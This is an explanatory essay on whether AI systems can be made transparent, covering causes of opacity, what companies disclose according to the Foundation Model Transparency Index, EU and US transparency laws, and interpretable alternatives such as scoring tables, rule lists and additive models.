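# Transparency in AI systems: can it be achieved, and can technology monitor technology?

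## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

An AI system is transparent when people can find out how it produces its outputs. Calls for transparency date from the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumer credit automatically. They now extend to systems that shortlist job applicants, allocate welfare and housing, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and write text or software on request. Transparency is also the most common principle in ethical frameworks for AI, according to a 2019 survey cited in *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024). However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports little consensus on what algorithmic transparency means. It also notes that governments often buy their AI tools from private vendors, which makes it harder for the public to learn what the tools do.

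Much of the difficulty comes from the way people now build these systems.

### Written rules and learned parameters

Suppose a bank wants a computer to screen loan applications. A programmer could write by hand a rule that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income. Anyone who can read the code can trace a refusal to the line that caused it. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls such programs transparent by design. Because a human wrote the code, another human can in principle follow it, although the bank may keep it private.

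Machine learning turns the procedure round. The bank supplies records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a training program works out the rule. In a very simple case the programmer fixes only the form of the calculation:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × existing debt + w₃ × age

The formula alone doesn't determine how heavily debt counts against an applicant, or whether it counts at all. That depends on the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are called *parameters*, or weights. Training starts with arbitrary values for the parameters and uses them to score past borrowers. It then measures how badly the scores match what those borrowers did, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The *model* is the formula with its learned parameters filled in. Two banks that run identical code can therefore refuse different people if they trained their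 models on different customers.

Since nobody writes the rule, it can be one that nobody wanted. Chesterman recounts in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem* that Amazon trained a résumé-screening program on ten years of data and had to shut it down. Its programmers had discovered that it marked down women's applications, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

The loan model above has four parameters, few enough for a loan officer to read off a card. Size and the way the parts combine make a model hard to follow, not learning from data in itself. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is also a function with learned parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the whole method into 200 lines of Python and trained the model on 32,000 first names, letter by letter. At each step, the program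 takes a name and has the model assign probabilities to the next letter. It then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next, and adjusts all 4,192 parameters to lower that penalty. An untrained model gives about equal probability to each of 27 symbols (the alphabet plus a marker for the edge of a name), so the average penalty starts near log 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 steps it has fallen to about 2.37. The typical probability on the right letter has then risen from about 4 percent to about 9 percent, which is enough for the model to produce invented names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

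None of the 200 lines contains a rule about what a name looks like. Karpathy writes, "The parameters are the knowledge of the model." The code also stays short as models grow. Willison, in *nanochat*, describes a more complete system by Karpathy that can hold a simple conversation. It has about 8,000 lines of code, 40 times as many as the name generator, and about 561 million parameters, more than 130,000 times as many. Current large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. A person who read one parameter a second, day and night, would need over three thousand years to read a hundred billion of them, and would still have to work out what they do together.

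### Why a system can be opaque

*Opacity*, the opposite of transparency, means that people cannot find out how a system works. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, and her scheme has become standard. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) builds on it, and Chesterman matches a very similar list of causes to remedies.

Sometimes the owner keeps a system's workings secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. Its maker treats the calculation as a trade secret. A defendant in Wisconsin challenged a sentence that relied partly on his COMPAS score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it, but required future scores to come with a written warning about the program's secrecy and the limits of its accuracy.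 A court or legislature can remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure, meaning the release of code, data, parameters or documents.

Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. Most people cannot read source code or a table of statistical weights, even when the owner discloses them. Courts and governments have long dealt with this by calling in experts. Some writers would rather train the public to understand models. Cobbe and colleagues think this puts the burden in the wrong place, because people often have little choice about whether a model is used to judge them, and it is unclear why they should also have to study it.

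Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is the mismatch between how a learned model calculates and how people reason. Neither disclosure nor ordinary expertise resolves this. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it arrived at its strategies, although they had every file. Chesterman sees only harder choices for this kind of opacity. Researchers may invent new forms of explanation, or society may accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or it may keep machines out of certain decisions altogether.

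A system can be opaque for several reasons at once. Once the four-parameter loan model is no longer secret, an expert can understand it in minutes, but removing the secrecy from a large language model still leaves the mismatch. Cobbe and colleagues add another cause, which they call unwitting opacity: the people who commission, build and use a system don't think to record what they did. To prevent this, they have to start keeping records before anyone complains.

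How much an outsider can learn about a model also depends on their access to it. A person with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and look at outputs. For example, an examiner could send the bank two applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores. *White-box access* also exposes the model's parameters and the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. The examiner could then read w₃ directly, or set it to zero and see who would get a loan. In a large language model, there are billions of these numbers and somebody still has to work out what they do, so white-box access removes the secrecy but not the mismatch. Black-box testing works on a model of any complexity, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

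### Neighbouring ideas

Writers use "transparency" in at least two senses. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), sets a more demanding standard, the need "to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which a system decides and learns. A company that published every parameter of a language model would go a long way towards meeting the first definition but could still fall short of the second. Here, *disclosure* means the release of information, and *technical transparency* means that a suitably placed person can find out how the system produces its outputs. Walmsley draws a similar line between outward transparency, which concerns developers' dealings with users and the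 media and may be straightforward to achieve, and functional transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings and is often much harder.

An *explanation* is an account of an output, or of the whole system, that a person can follow. It may or may not accurately describe what happened inside the system. *Auditability* means that a system can be examined independently and systematically against a standard, and Verma and colleagues define it so that it does not require transparency. COMPAS shows why this distinction is useful. Although its formula stayed secret, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did, and found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk label.

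*Accountability* is a relation between people or institutions. Cobbe and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor owes an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, and the forum can question the account and impose consequences. The bank can be the actor, but a model cannot, because it has no job to lose and pays no damages. Transparency affects the quality of the account, but the forum's power to act on it has to come from elsewhere.

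### Who needs to know what

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) argues that a system is transparent only in relation to someone, to the degree that it can answer the questions that person has a right or duty to ask. In the loan example, these questions differ from person to person.

| Audience | Typical question | Purpose | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
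| The applicant | What counted against me, and what would have changed the result? | To correct an error, contest the refusal or reapply | Records of the one decision, and a way to rerun it with changed facts |
| The loan officer (operator) | When is the score unreliable? | To know when to overrule it | Test results for applicants of different kinds |
| The regulator | Does the bank treat groups of applicants equally? | To enforce the law | Statistics over many decisions, and the power to demand more |
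| The researcher | Which part of the calculation causes this behaviour? | To find faults and their general causes | Parameters, training data, freedom to experiment |
| The public | What is the system for, and how often does it go wrong? | To decide whether anyone should use it | Published purposes and outcomes |

An answer that is useful for one row of the table may be useless for another. A perfect explanation of one refusal cannot show the regulator whether the bank treats women and men alike, and approval rates do not help an applicant whose income the bank mistyped. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom Brännström and colleagues quote, argues that what must be disclosed depends on the right it supports. People need to see the errors to use a right to correction, and they need to see the factors used to exercise a right against discrimination.

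Brännström and colleagues applied the idea to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list. It scores most candidates automatically and sends the rest to human evaluators, but the list doesn't show whether a machine or a person judged a given candidate, although the vendor's system holds that information. The vendor would have to add a column to the list to fix this, and better explanations of neural networks would not help. The municipality's own process also had gaps that predated any AI. Recruiters and the hiring manager chose the shortlist in a meeting without formally recording their reasons, so there was no documented answer for a rejected candidate who asked about that stage. The case shows that much opacity can come from outside the model, but it is a single case, and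 the framework deliberately leaves out whether the recipient would understand an answer, which is most of the problem for Burrell's second and third causes.

### Seeing, understanding and changing

The best-known critique of transparency as an ideal is Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that calls for transparency assume that observing a system gives insight, that insight amounts to knowing how the system works, and that whoever knows how it works can govern it. They list ten ways this reasoning fails, drawing as much on the history of open government as on computing. A few of them apply strongly to learned models.

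The link from seeing a system to understanding it is the weakest. When Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the design and still could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford add that people come to understand complex systems by interacting with them, and hardly ever by looking alone, which suggests that permission to run and alter a model is more useful than a document about it. An organisation required to disclose information can also hide one damaging page among hundreds of reams of paper, and a file of several hundred billion parameters has much the same effect even when nobody intends to conceal anything. Code, training data and test data together show a system at only one moment, and the model that an examiner studied in March may not be the one that handles applications in June.

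Understanding a system can also fail to bring about change for other reasons. Exposure works on those who have something to fear from it, and the data-broker industry, which trades in personal information, has so far survived criticism. An applicant who learns exactly which parameter led a bank to refuse them gains no power over the bank. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should hold systems to account by looking across them, at the institutions, data and staff around the code, as well as inside them.

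Their examples make a strong case that transparency is never sufficient, but a weaker case that accountability is possible without it. Most later writers accept the first point and resist the second. Cobbe and colleagues accept the critique but base their own proposal on records from every stage of a decision process, because a court or regulator with nothing to examine cannot deliberate. Walmsley gives a more technical reason for needing transparency. Making a predictive system fairer can reduce its accuracy somewhat, and nobody can judge that trade-off without knowing how much a characteristic such as race or sex contributes to the output. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make the two sides compatible in *Transparent to whom?* by adding the condition of a critical audience. Disclosure serves accountability when somebody is able and willing to use it.

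Where nobody can understand the system, Walmsley proposes contestability as a substitute. The person affected could challenge an output, and the institution would have to reconsider it, even if nobody could reconstruct the calculation. For many applicants, this protection would be more useful than an explanation. It still requires some disclosure, because applicants can contest little if they don't know that a model scored their application or what data it used.

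Unlike the rest of the critique, the claim that engineers with full access cannot explain their own models describes the tools of the 2010s, and better tools could overturn it. This raises two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether people can come to understand learned models, by building simpler ones, obtaining sound explanations, or reading the internals of large ones. The second is whether automated tools can check and monitor these systems where people cannot understand them. If they can, that would be enough for some purposes. Chesterman observes that medicine approves treatments based on clinical trials even when nobody knows quite how the treatments work. But courts do not sentence people based on results alone, because the legitimacy of a sentence also depends on the reasoning behind it.

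## How much can disclosure reveal?

A developer can release an AI system's source code, parameters, training data, documentation, test results and usage figures. An expert can learn something from each, but can rarely tell why the system gave a particular output.

### What an expert could learn from each release

Source code contains the steps that people wrote. With the bank's code, an examiner could see which fields of the application form the program reads, how it fills in a missing income and what kind of error the training program tries to reduce. They would also see any rule that a programmer added by hand, such as an automatic refusal below a certain score. Many faults occur in these parts of the code. But the code doesn't include what the model learned in training, so a bank could publish every line without helping the public understand who gets a loan.

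Parameters fill the gap in one sense. Anyone who has them as well as the code can run the complete model on as many invented applicants as they like, or train it further. With the four-parameter loan formula, they can also read off how heavily debt counts. This stops working once a model combines its inputs in intermediate steps, as neural networks do. Here is a tiny invented example, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

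a = max(0, income − 2 × debt)

b = max(0, income − 60)

score = a − 1.5 × b

The expression max(0, …) turns any negative result into zero. For an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, a is 30 and b is zero, so another thousand dollars of income raises the score by one point. If the same applicant had a debt of 30, a would also be zero, and another thousand would change nothing. For someone with an income of 80 and a debt of 10, another thousand adds one point through a and subtracts one and a half through b, so the score falls. How much income counts in this model therefore depends on the applicant. It can't be read from the individual parameters either, because halving both terms inside b and doubling the 1.5 to 3 gives a model with different parameters and the same outputs.

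A reader can work through every case here because each of the two intermediate steps is either zero or active, giving at most four combinations. Ten steps allow up to 1,024 combinations. Three hundred steps, given enough inputs, allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and large language models have far more steps than that. Other machine learning methods can pose the same difficulty. De Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) describes bagging, a method that trains several hundred decision trees (flow charts of simple questions), each on a different random sample of the data, and combines their votes. Anyone can follow a single tree, but the decision depends on the votes of all of them.

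Training data would let an expert look for faults at their source. For example, past staff may have labelled applicants with prejudice, the records of a minority group may be sparse and full of errors, or a harmless-looking variable such as neighbourhood may stand in for race. The data can't show whether the model picked up a given pattern, especially if the developer tried to correct for it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the suspect records, which is cheap for a loan model and expensive for a language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, at $10 million.

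Documentation is usually a model card, which briefly describes a model and its intended uses, or a longer technical report. Good documentation covers the system's purpose, its known weaknesses and who is responsible for it, little of which an expert could recover from the parameters. However, the developer writes it, and a reader with no other access to the system has to take it on trust.

Test results are easier to check, at least in principle. Developers commonly hold back part of their data, often a fifth, and score the trained model on these unseen examples. The results show how often the model is right on similar cases, but not why, and they are a poor guide to applicants who differ from those in the test. They can also overstate the model's accuracy if some of the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Readers therefore need to know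 how much the test and training data overlap.

Usage figures cover how many people rely on a system, where they are and what they do with it. A regulator could use them to decide which systems to examine first. They don't measure the quality of the answers people received.

### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measurement of disclosure. It covers companies that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Index, and its latest edition, the third, is from December 2025.

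The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests and risks, and the remaining 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its draft score, and these exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

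The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The table shows the average share of available points that companies earned in selected areas, starting with the least disclosed.

| Area | Average | What the 13 companies disclosed |
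|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points |
| Usage data | 25% | None gave detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used for the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | IBM and Writer disclosed most of what the Index asks for, most others little |
| Acquisition of training data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
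| Risks | 32% | Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results, two published the means to repeat the tests, and none gave the overlap with training data |
| Acceptable use | 69% | All stated which uses they permit and prohibit |

The 17-point fall since 2024 needs careful interpretation because the researchers rewrote the Index in between. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are revised, and nine are unchanged. The researchers deliberately raised the standard in several of the revisions. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities vaguely, but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

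The group of companies changed as well. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newly scored companies all did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of companies that cooperated when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent. In their 2024 reports, companies had published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and a company that doesn't submit a report gives up much of that opportunity.

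Some of the decline in transparency is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its transparency score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible behaviour.

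Publishing a model's parameters, often called releasing open weights, does not guarantee wider disclosure. IBM and AI21 Labs do both and average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also published the parameters of their flagship models, average 30. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that outsiders can use to train and run its model, and only IBM described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller release is possible by publishing the parameters, data and training code of a national model.

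The Index measures disclosure, not technical transparency. A point for stating a model's size counts as much as a point for publishing a test of its risks. A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information or that a contract forbids its release. IBM's score of 95 means that an outsider can find out a great deal about how IBM made Granite, but not that anyone, even at IBM, can explain why Granite produced one word rather than another.

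### Reasons for withholding

De Laat begins from the position that everything about a predictive system should be open to everybody, and tests it against four objections.

One objection to disclosure is privacy. The bank's training data contain the debts and missed payments of real people, and data brokers would soon obtain this information if the bank published it. De Laat would let individuals inspect their own entries and let only oversight bodies see the full data set. The objection is sound for the training data, but it gives the bank little reason to withhold its code or test results.

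Gaming is harder to deal with. De Laat compares predictive systems with hotel rankings to show when it is a danger. A hotel that learns that cleanliness counts will clean its rooms, which is what guests wanted. Predictive models rely instead on proxies, variables that correlate with an outcome. If applicants learn that using credit cards counts against them, they can get rid of their cards without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the model's predictions worse. Tax evaders could likewise stop making the large charitable donations that attract inspectors' attention. The danger varies by variable, because people can't change their age, and avoiding other proxies has drawbacks.

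De Laat also fears that publishing a model which treats race or religion as a warning sign would stigmatise people of that race or religion. Keeping the model secret seems a poor remedy, though, because it would also protect the practice from challenge.

One objection to disclosure is that competitors could copy the model. De Laat points out that companies do prosper with open-source software, but he accepts that few want to work that way. As a compromise, he proposes that oversight boards sworn to secrecy inspect the systems, beginning with those used for public purposes.

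The remaining objection is that disclosure brings little understanding, because even experts can't interpret the more accurate models. De Laat would put interpretability first, by choosing models that people can follow or by adding explanations afterwards. Large language models, for which his first remedy is hardly available, have strengthened this objection more than the other three.

De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should have full access, that affected individuals should receive an explanation of their own cases, and that the general public should normally get neither data nor model. This fits the objections, since privacy, gaming and competition are reasons to withhold material from the public but not from an examiner bound to secrecy. The weakness is that it depends on the examiner being competent, independent and well funded, which the public has little means of checking. The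 journalists who exposed the unequal error rates of COMPAS had no official role.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues for more disclosure, from a different starting point. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another, has interests of its own, and knows things the other can't see. For example, a landlord's managing agent might hire a friend's building firm. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the organisations that design and use decision systems, some of them private, as the agents. An agent that has built a cheap or biased system has a strong incentive to claim that disclosure would help people game the system or would reveal trade secrets, because the secrecy that keeps out cheats and competitors also hides poor work. Regulators therefore shouldn't accept such claims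 at face value.

They also define gaming more narrowly than companies tend to, counting only behaviour that wins people a favourable decision they don't deserve. An applicant who learns that debt counts heavily and pays some of it off isn't gaming the system, because paying it off makes them a better borrower.

Their procedure begins with the organisation reporting its error profile, meaning how often its system errs in each direction and how the errors fall across groups. This reveals little about the system, and a bank could do it without disclosing any parameters. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or run mostly in one direction, the law should presume that further disclosure is due, and the organisation would have to justify its secrecy. Further disclosure could come in stages and differ by audience. Competitors, applicants and regulators want different things, so a detail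 that is risky to give to one may be safe to give to another.

Suppose the bank's model seldom approves a bad borrower but often refuses a good one. Bad loans cost the bank money, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt the applicants, so this pattern suggests a design that favors the bank over the public. In lending, however, wrongful refusals are hard to measure, because the bank can't find out whether the applicants its model rejects would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway or traces loans they got elsewhere. The first step of the procedure is easier where outcomes become known regardless of the decision.

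Both accounts reject the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. But De Laat treats companies' insistence on secrecy as a political fact to work around, while Cofone and Strandburg treat it as a claim that companies must prove.

The Index gives some reason to test such claims. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their parameters from theft to earn the Index's point for it, and the researchers think disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all. IBM earned every point for the inputs to its model and is still in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and its model is small, so its example is weak evidence of how much the leading developers could reveal without hurting their business.

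### What the law demands

The main European law is the EU AI Act of 2024. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four main duties, which the European Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by bodily characteristics, must tell the people exposed to it. Organisations must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless it has had real human review or editorial control. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

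These duties require organisations to tell people that AI is present, but not to explain how a system reaches its outputs. An organisation that uses AI to read people's emotions must disclose that the system is operating but need not disclose its purpose. The chatbot duty doesn't cover a credit-scoring model that has no direct contact with the applicant.

The rules that would help the loan applicant apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for credit scoring, CV sorting and exam marking, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Suppliers will have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give the organisations that use the systems instructions covering accuracy and limitations. Those organisations will have to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

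In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using its present model for years without meeting these duties if it leaves the design alone.

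The Act comes closer to de Laat's scheme for general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 require developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary of the training content. The July regulation lets the AI Office demand information from the companies it supervises, inspect them and fine them for misleading answers. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation they need through the market regulators.

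American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trains such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of those assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. This requirement is a modest version of the burden that Cofone and Strandburg want to impose.

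New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will place similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has required employers since 1 January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. The notice lets workers learn that a model was involved, but it doesn't have to include what counted against them.

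None of these laws requires a developer to publish code, parameters or training data. Except for the European summary of training content, they also do little about the areas where the Index found the least disclosure. SB 53 would not require a company to reveal how much computing power it used, or how many people use its model and for what.

### Compliance and readership

It is too early to judge compliance with Article 50. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

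Voluntary promises have a longer but mixed record. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models' parameters from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing on the subject. A year later, after the Index had included a specific question about it, eight of the Index's 13 companies disclosed their measures. The two groups of companies are not the same, but the researchers credit the Index with prompting some of the new disclosures. Google had publicly committed to release documentation for its models, but was so late with Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models score only slightly higher on the Index than those that didn't.

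Some people do read disclosures. The first edition of the Index, which was based on such reading, informed the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. But these readers are specialists, and even they miss a good deal. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues compared their own search of public documents with that of an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which searched the same kinds of sources. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. It was better at collecting scattered facts about how companies distribute and monitor their models, and worse at reading long technical documents closely, which is necessary for answering questions about training data.

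A team of experts can spend weeks on public documents and still miss facts on a tenth of its questions, so a rejected loan applicant has little chance of finding what matters. Automated search can reduce that work, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and the researchers needed expert knowledge to identify it.

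## Can opaque models be replaced by models people can read?

An *interpretable model*, such as the four-parameter loan formula, is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use such models for decisions on matters like bail, medical treatment and credit, instead of using opaque models and explaining them afterwards.

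An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, the organisation could use it and discard the original. If it agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, it wrongly explains the other 10 percent, and the people affected can't tell whether their case is among them. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it, because people can read its calculation directly.

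Many organisations accept opacity because they expect complex models to be more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

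Complexity also makes errors in use more likely. The COMPAS risk score needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks have an independent 1 percent chance of mistyping each entry, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

### Three kinds of readable model

A *scoring table* awards points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand, but an algorithm can also learn one from data. Rudin gives one that estimates whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. The right-hand column applies it to a 22-year-old parole applicant with one prior arrest, for breaking a local ordinance.

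| Fact | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

A total of 2 means a risk of 73.1 percent. The same person would have a total of 1 at age 30, which means a risk of 50 percent, and a total of 0 at age 45, which means 26.9 percent. The applicant's lawyer can see that the ordinance arrest alone raised the estimate from 50 to 73.1 percent, and can ask whether such a minor offence should count for so much.

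A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. This one comes from CORELS, an algorithm that learned it from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
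4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, CORELS adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for these data in under a minute.

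For the 22-year-old parole applicant, the rule list predicts no arrest, although the scoring table gave a high risk. The models cover different periods, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Anyone can see that the table adds a point for a single ordinance arrest, while the list requires at least two prior offences to predict an arrest at that age.

An *additive model* is more flexible. Each input contributes its own curve, and the model adds up the contributions:

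score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(temperature) + …

Every f in the loan formula is a straight line, but in an additive model it can bend or jump to fit the data. A reader can follow a prediction by reading the height of each curve at the person's value and adding the heights together. In a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, for instance, the age curve contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps.

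### How accurate they are

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared CORELS with COMPAS on the Florida records. Across ten test samples, the rule lists correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 66.5 percent of the time on average, against 66.0 percent for COMPAS, a difference well within the variation between samples. The rule lists also had the same kind of racial gap in wrongful high-risk labels that ProPublica had found in COMPAS. But the list printed above uses only age, sex and prior offences, which narrows down the possible sources of that gap.

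This result is strong evidence against paying for a secret questionnaire with more than 130 items. It is less informative about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is closer to the bank's case. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted defaults just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

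The best-known medical case began in the mid-1990s, when a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, made of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have endangered them.

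The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the loan formula, in which they could change the weight for asthma. On one data set, logistic regression was a good deal less accurate than a neural network. It had a 77 percent chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived, compared with 86 percent for the neural network.

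Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that much of this sacrifice may be unnecessary. They trained an additive model on another data set from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8 percent of the time, slightly above the 84.6 to 84.9 percent of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, and about level with the old neural network. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see this on the asthma graph and delete or redraw the graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed suspiciously lower risk. The model could not show the reasons for these patterns, so somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients to recognise the asthma error, and the researchers could only suspect that the other two patterns had a similar cause.

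### Why a simple model often exists

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts that the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Suppose the bank tests its models on 1,000 past borrowers and each is right about two-thirds of the time. Chance alone typically moves such a result by about 1.5 percentage points, so the bank can't reliably tell whether a model that scores 67 percent is better than one that scores 66. Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

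Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set of models that perform about equally well is often large for data on lending, health and criminal justice. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. This randomness, or noise, makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. A complex model fits the noise in its training sample and does badly on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler family is then likely to contain a model that is nearly as accurate.

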